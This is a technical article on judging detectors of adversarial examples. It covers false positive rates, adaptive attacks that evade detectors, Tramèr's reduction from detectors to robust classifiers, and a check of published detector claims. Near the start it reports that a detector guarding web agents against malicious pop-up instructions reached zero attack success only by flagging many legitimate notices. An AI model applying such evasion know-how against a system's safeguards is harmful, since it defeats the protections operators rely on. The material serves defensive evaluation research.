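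A rise in the flag rate takes longer to detect in a small group. A group that sends 200 inputs a day produces about two flags a day at a 1% FPR, and an increase to four could easily be chance. Over 30 days, the same doubling raises the total from 60 flags to 120, which is very unlikely to be chance.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that updating a detector can greatly increase its false positives. The paper studies a related kind of detector, which protects AI agents that operate websites from malicious instructions on a page. After the researchers retrained one such detector on their own pop-up attacks, the attack success rate fell from 91.5% to zero with one agent and from 87.0% to zero with another. They then replaced the malicious pop-ups with legitimate notices. Retraining had raised the false alarm rate on these pages from 1.1%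 to 38.9% with the first agent and to 76.7% with the second, an increase that a test on attacks alone would have missed. The detector had apparently learned to react to pop-ups in general.

Automatic tests can warn of changes in the inputs earlier. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) compares a window of recent, unlabelled inputs with data from before launch. Zhou and colleagues suggest a similar method. If a window looked suspicious, the operator would slow traffic from its source, start a more resource-intensive defence or ask a person to inspect the inputs. Both methods test whether the inputs have changed, so a harmless change can also set off the alarm.

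### What live data without labels can't show

The operator always knows the flag rate, r, which is the share of all live inputs that the detector flags. It combines caught attacks and false positives:

r = πD + (1 − π)F

When attacks are rare, the flag rate r is almost the same as the FPR. If r is 3% and attacks make up at most 0.1% of inputs, the FPR must be between 2.9% and 3.0%. But if the operator has no upper limit for the share of attacks, a rise in r from 1% to 3% could mean that the FPR has tripled or that attacks now make up about 2% of inputs.

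An audit of flagged inputs helps because a successful attack produces a wrong label, so any flagged input that the classifier labeled correctly can't be a successful attack. The audit also gives an estimate of B, the share of all inputs that are both correctly classified and flagged. If the detector flags 3% of inputs and the classifier was right on 300 of 400 audited flags, B is about 2.25%, give or take 0.13 percentage points. To estimate system accuracy as well, reviewers need to label a random sample of accepted inputs.

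Flagged inputs that the classifier mislabelled are harder to interpret because people often can't see an adversarial alteration. A reviewer may not know whether such an input was attacked or the classifier made an ordinary mistake.

The detection rate in deployment is even harder to measure. If the detector in the million-input example misses 50 of the 100 daily attacks, those 50 are among about 990,000 accepted inputs. Reviewers would have to examine nearly 60,000 of these inputs for a 95% chance of seeing even one missed attack, and they might mistake it for an ordinary error.

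## Testing the claim against an informed attacker

An operator can hardly measure a detector's detection rate on live inputs, so most of the evidence about that rate has to come from tests before launch. A claim of preserved accuracy needs this evidence, because a detector that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero and leaves the classifier's clean accuracy unchanged, but misses every attack.

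A detector that flags 5% of all inputs at random is hardly better, since it catches only 5% of attacks. A detection rate is informative only if it is well above the FPR at the same threshold.

The choice of attack matters as much as the threshold. Many papers test a detector with fixed attacks, which are designed to fool the classifier without accounting for the detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about both, and each altered image must fool the classifier and pass the detector.

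### Early detectors under stronger attacks

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded all ten of the detectors they tested, and on CIFAR-10 their changes to the images were too small for people to see. Keeping a detector's details secret helped little. Against one MNIST detector, an attacker with only a similar detector trained on different images still succeeded 98% of the time.

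Several detectors failed on CIFAR-10 against a stronger general-purpose attack that wasn't designed to evade them. They either missed attacks or had very high false positive rates (FPRs). The last column of the table is one minus the FPR.

| Detector | Attacks caught | FPR | Highest possible system accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained to recognise altered images (two designs) | 70% | 40% | 60% |
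| Metzen and colleagues' detector | 81% | 28% | 72% |
| Multi-stage detector, first stage only | 56% | 40% | 60% |
| Multi-stage detector, all stages | not given | 98% | 2% |

Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of simpler attacks in the same study, so testing with those attacks alone would have made it look much more effective. In fairness, the designers of the two networks in the first row had made no claim about CIFAR-10.

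Carlini and Wagner recommended that papers report at least the detection rate at a 1% FPR, instead of only the detector's accuracy.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, combined three detectors so that an image was rejected if any of them flagged it. They evaded the combination on CIFAR-10 with an average L2 change of 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the undefended classifier. Images that evaded one of the three detectors also evaded another in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair. Combining such detectors may therefore add false positives with each detector while giving little protection against an informed attacker.

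### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Testers can't try every possible attack, so a high detection rate may only mean that the attack they used was weak. Tramèr found a way to judge such a result without building a stronger attack.

He begins with two invented claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that an ordinary classifier has a robust accuracy of 90% at an L∞ budget of 4/255, meaning it labels 90% of images correctly under every alteration within that budget. Specialists would doubt this, because the best figure known at the time was about 79%. The second is that a defence that can flag inputs instead of labelling them has a robust accuracy with detection of 90% at 8/255. An image counts towards that figure only if the system labels the clean version correctly and either correctly labels or flags every altered version within the budget. The requirement for clean images stops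 a detector that flags everything from scoring 100%.

The second claim is harder to judge, but Tramèr proved that it implies the first. If a system with a detector has a robust accuracy with detection of R at distance ε, one can turn it into a classifier that never refuses and has a robust accuracy of at least R at distance ε/2. Given an input z, the new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the original system on z. If it accepts z, return its label.
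2. If it flags z, search all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

To see why this works, suppose the original system is robust at distance ε on a clean image x. Let z be an altered copy at most ε/2 away from x.

- Suppose the system accepts z. Its label must be right, because z is within ε of x and the system never accepts a wrong label there.
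- Suppose the system flags z. The search will find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the system accepts x. It may find a different accepted image, x′, but that image can't be far from x.

The last step uses the triangle inequality, which says that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is also within ε of x, and any label the system accepts there must be correct. The new classifier therefore labels z correctly. The same argument holds for every image on which the original system was robust, and for every measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality.

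The new classifier also has at least the clean accuracy of the system it came from, because it returns the same label for every clean input the system accepts and attempts an answer for those the system rejects. If the original classifier had 95% clean accuracy and the detector lowered system accuracy to 92%, the theorem guarantees only 92% for the new classifier.

### The same idea in error-correcting codes

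Engineers have long used this relationship to send messages over unreliable lines. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If noise flips one or two digits, the result is never a valid word, so the receiver can detect the error. If only one digit flips, the receiver can also correct it by choosing the nearest valid word, since 001 is closer to 000 than to 111.

Tramèr compares a clean image to a valid codeword and an adversarial example to a codeword damaged in transmission. A detector only has to notice that the word is invalid, while a classifier has to recover the original, which is possible only for half as much damage.

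### Why an impractical classifier still matters

Nobody could run the new classifier on real images. On CIFAR-10 with ε/2 = 4/255, each of the 3,072 colour values can take up to nine levels, so the search may have to cover as many as 9³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. A program could search a small part of that space, but then the guarantee would no longer hold.

Tramèr argues that a robust classifier would be remarkable even if it needed unlimited computing time, because researchers don't know how to turn extra computing time into robustness. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained on adversarial examples can reach 100% robust accuracy on their training images but do much worse on new ones, which suggests that they lack data rather than computing power. For one artificial task, other researchers have proved that robustness requires more data, regardless of computing power. The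 construction uses a finished detector and needs no more training data, so it would avoid the data shortage that seems to limit robust classifiers.

He concedes that the question is open. If somebody found a way to gain robustness from computing time alone, a strong detector would be less surprising.

### Keeping clean accuracy and catching every attack

Tramèr also proved a result in the opposite direction, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector runs the classifier on an input z, then searches for another input within ε/2 of z that gets a different label. If it finds one, it flags z. Otherwise it accepts z and returns its label.

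Suppose z is an altered copy of x, at most ε away, and the detector accepts z. The classifier must then give every input within ε/2 of z the same label as z. The midpoint between x and z is within ε/2 of both, and a robust classifier labels it correctly because it is that close to x. So the label of z is also correct.

This time clean accuracy does fall. The detector accepts a clean image only if the classifier gives the same label to every input within ε/2 of it. The theorem therefore guarantees a system accuracy equal to the classifier's robust accuracy, which is usually well below its clean accuracy.

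*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), which describes a fast form of adversarial training, reports figures that show the size of the loss for CIFAR-10 networks trained at different budgets. The robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, a standard group of four attacks. The last two columns follow from the reverse construction.

| Classifier's budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Budget the detector would cover | Accuracy lost to refusals |
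|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.0% | 76.1% | 4/255 | 12.9 points |
| 4/255 | 85.7% | 62.1% | 8/255 | 23.6 points |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 42.4% | 16/255 | 37.4 points |

All the lost points are false positives on images that the classifier labels correctly but could be made to mislabel. The true losses may be larger, because AutoAttack doesn't find every successful alteration.

Together, the two theorems show how strong a claim it is that a detector keeps all of a classifier's clean accuracy and also catches every attack within ε. If that were true, the first theorem implies that a classifier would exist whose robust accuracy at ε/2 was as high as the original classifier's clean accuracy. The networks in the table fall 13 to 37 points short of that.

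For certain classification tasks, researchers have proved that the gap can't close, because a classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy. Tramèr notes that his theorem extends such results to detectors. A limit proved for classifiers at distance ε applies to detectors at distance 2ε. (The printed paper has ε/2 here, but the theorem supports only 2ε.)

### A check for published claims

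Few papers report robust accuracy with detection, but a reader can work out a minimum for it from three common figures:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (FPR + missed-attack rate + clean error)

The missed-attack rate is one minus the detection rate, and clean error is one minus clean accuracy. An image counts as a failure only if the classifier mislabels it when clean, the detector flags it when clean, or some altered version of it gets past the detector and is mislabeled. An image that fails in more than one of these ways may be counted more than once, so the detector's designers may be claiming even more than the result suggests.

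The reader then compares the result with the best robust accuracy of ordinary classifiers at half the budget. If the detector's figure is much higher, either its designers have made a breakthrough in robust classification or the attack they tested it with was too weak.

A detector's claimed figures can sound ordinary and still be implausible. Suppose a CIFAR-10 system has 95% clean accuracy, a 5% FPR and a 95% detection rate at 8/255. Its robust accuracy with detection is at least 85%, which implies a classifier with 85% robust accuracy at 4/255, six points above the 79% that Tramèr gives as the best in 2021. To stay within 79%, the system would have to miss at least 11% of attacks.

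His main example is a detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021. They had tested it with an adaptive attack, on CIFAR-10 images with L2 alterations of up to 4. Clean error was 5%, the detector missed at most 19% of attacks and its FPR was at most 20%. The minimum is therefore

1 − (5% + 19% + 20%) = 56%

The best classifier Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of only 10% at half that distance, an L2 budget of 2. He concluded that a stronger attack could probably break the detector. Even if the reported results are correct, the detector doesn't preserve accuracy, because with an FPR of 20% and a clean accuracy of 95%, the system's accuracy is between 75% and 80%.

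The MNIST test of the same detector had a more basic problem. It allowed L2 alterations of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Within that limit, an attacker can often replace a 1 with a clean image of a 7. A detector that flags 20% of clean images will accept about 80% of such replacements, yet the published missed-attack rate was at most 5%.

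### Fourteen published defences

Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors and found that 12 implied a classifier more robust than any then known. The table shows eight of the 14, including several from Aldahdooh and colleagues' comparison.

| Detector | Test set and distance | Budget ε | Robust accuracy with detection, at least | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, L2 | 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
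| KD+BU | CIFAR-10, L2 | 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 | 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10, L∞ | 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L∞ | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 | 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet, L∞ | 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

Only two detectors, one by Roth and colleagues and one by Jha and colleagues, stayed within what robust classifiers could do. Most of the other papers had tested only fixed attacks. The check would have been a useful warning about feature squeezing, which He and colleagues evaded on every correctly classified MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they tried.

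Certified defences are a good test of the theory because their robustness is mathematically proven, so a weak attack can't inflate the results. One certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 4/255, which implies a detector with 39% at 8/255 that is impractical to run. The best certified detector at 8/255, which is practical to run, had 37%. At twice those perturbation sizes, the classifier had 33% and the detector had 32%. The two lines of research used different methods but reached almost the same trade-off.

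Better classifiers have since raised the target for detectors. SortNet, a 2022 network with a small Lipschitz constant, has a certified accuracy of 40.4% at 8/255. The reverse construction turns it into a detector with the same certified accuracy at 16/255, compared with 32% for the earlier certified detector.

### What the check can't settle

The check applies a worst-case standard to results from fixed attacks. If the claim is only that a detector catches certain known attacks, the reported figures may be accurate even when they fail the check, but they can't support a claim of protection against an informed attacker.

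Passing this test proves little, since a detector with a modest claim may still do worse than it claims under a better attack. The figure of 12 out of 14 also can't be used to estimate how many detectors in general make implausible claims, because Tramèr chose these papers partly for how easily their results could be converted and left out those that gave only an AUROC.

The proof doesn't cover patch attacks, because the usual measure of a patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Suppose one small patch in the top left corner turns image x into z, and another small patch in the bottom right turns z into x′. Then x and x′ differ in two opposite corners, and a single patch covering both would have to cover most of the picture. The detector's guarantee for small patches around x therefore doesn't extend to x′.

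### Bringing the comparison up to date

The classifier figures in Tramèr's survey date from 2021 or earlier, and the best models have since changed. The public benchmark *RobustBench* ranks classifiers by accuracy under AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a very large WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues as first in the benchmark's CIFAR-10 ranking. A detector that only just failed the check in 2021 might therefore pass today. For the claim of Raghuram and colleagues to pass, the classifier figure would have to rise much more, from 10% to 56% at an L2 budget of 2.

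The ranking covers few budgets. *VanillaBench* (2026) took 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from it at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 20 at an L2 budget of 0.5, none of them published after 2024. Because the check halves the detector's budget, these rankings apply directly only to detectors tested at 16/255 or at an L2 budget of 1.0. Detectors tested at the common budget of 8/255 require a classifier result at 4/255. The fast training method's 62.1% is recent, but it is lower than the 79% from 2021 because the method is built for speed. The safest course is to download a leading robust model and run AutoAttack on it at half the detector's budget.

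### Recent detectors at a stated false positive rate

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested five detectors in 2026, each against an adaptive attack aimed at it. One detector was their own verifier, the second network that checks the classifier's answers. The other four used the classifier's confidence, an "energy" score computed from all its raw outputs, the Mahalanobis distance, and a logistic regression on its hidden activity. The table shows the share of successful attacks, with L∞ changes of up to 8/255, that each detector caught at a 5% FPR. STL-10 is another set of colour photographs in ten classes.

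| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 38.8% | 41.7% | 46.9% |
| Confidence | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Energy | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Logistic regression | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Random flagging would have caught 5%, so the four older types did worse than chance. Their AUROC on CIFAR-10 was at most 0.03, meaning the detectors nearly always scored altered images as more normal than clean ones. An operator who checked only the false positive rate would not have noticed this failure in any of the four.

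The verifier is much better but still misses most attacks, catching 21.5% on CIFAR-10 at a 1% FPR. Two L∞ attacks not used in its training gave almost the same results as the one that was. Its advantage came mainly from training on attacks aimed at the verifier itself. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, removing that training cut the share of attacks caught from 46.2% to 0.2%.

On CIFAR-10, one variant of the verifier caught 48.9% of attacks and the full version caught 42.8%, each at its calibrated threshold, but the variant was less accurate on clean images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far treat this as a trade-off. The lower accuracy may matter little to the user, because the original classifier supplies the labels and both versions are calibrated to the same target FPR of 5%.

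The full version passes the plausibility check easily. At its calibrated thresholds on CIFAR-10, the FPR was 5.55%, the missed-attack rate 57.2% and the clean error 6.6%, so robust accuracy with detection is at least 31%. Since the attack fooled the classifier on nearly every image, the true figure can't be much above 40%. The fast-trained classifier in the earlier table reaches 42.4% at the same budget without refusing any images. However, its clean accuracy is only 79.8%, while the system with the verifier answers at least 87.9% of clean images correctly. Which system is better depends on how often attacks occur.

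The verifier's protection also depends on which distance measure limits the attack. With L2 changes of up to 3.0, it caught only 2.7% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 5% FPR and 2.4% on SVHN. That limit allows a larger total change than the L∞ budget, which allows an L2 distance of at most 1.7 on images this size. On STL-10, whose original pictures have nine times as many pixels, the same L2 limit is tighter relative to image size, and the verifier caught 62.0%.

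*A Few Large Shifts* reports much higher figures under its own adaptive attack. A classifier trained on adversarial examples labelled 55.88% of attacked images correctly, and the share rose to 83.08% when the detector's flags also counted as successes. A far weaker classifier labelled only 6.84% correctly, but the share with flags still reached 77.44%, so nearly all of the protection in that case came from the detector. These shares seem to cover only attacked images, and subtracting false positives and clean errors would lower them. Without that subtraction, 83% at a budget of 8/255 would imply a classifier more robust at 4/255 than the best classifier of 2021. A result this close to the limit deserves to be tested by an outside team.

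Other recent tests are harder to compare. Zhou and colleagues report that their detector withstood an adaptive attack while controlling its false alarm rate, but it tests batches of images, and the check requires rates for single images. The local-centroid detector in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* withstood a tailored attack at small budgets, though the paper acknowledges that some attacks would evade it at a larger budget.

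An adaptive test needs an attack designed to evade the detector, not just one the detector hasn't seen. In one setting, *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* selects the detector's features using one attack and measures detection on another, at a target FPR of 2%. This shows whether the detector generalises, but the second attack wasn't designed to avoid those features.

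### Attackers who want false alarms

An informed attacker may also want the detector to flag an input. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) studies altered texts that the classifier still labels correctly but the detector misjudges. On a collection of news articles, the attack lowered the accuracy of the three detectors by 18.9, 49.8 and 47.0 percentage points. It lowered the classifiers' accuracy by an average of 2.4 to 5.9 points, depending on the detector.

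A detector can flag an altered text that the classifier still labels correctly. If the system refuses flagged inputs, it loses a correct answer, and if people review the flags, an attacker can overwhelm them with alarms. Robust accuracy with detection doesn't measure this harm, because it counts any flag on an altered input as a success. The ordinary false positive rate doesn't measure it either, because it covers only clean texts.

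*RedHerring Attack* proposes a simple defence that also considers the classifier's confidence. Attacks that change the label usually lower that confidence, but the RedHerring attack doesn't. For one detector, the defence raised average accuracy on RedHerring texts from 34.9% to 82.6%. The paper found a clear trade-off between detecting this kind of attack and detecting ordinary ones, so an operator would have to measure performance on both before adopting the defence.
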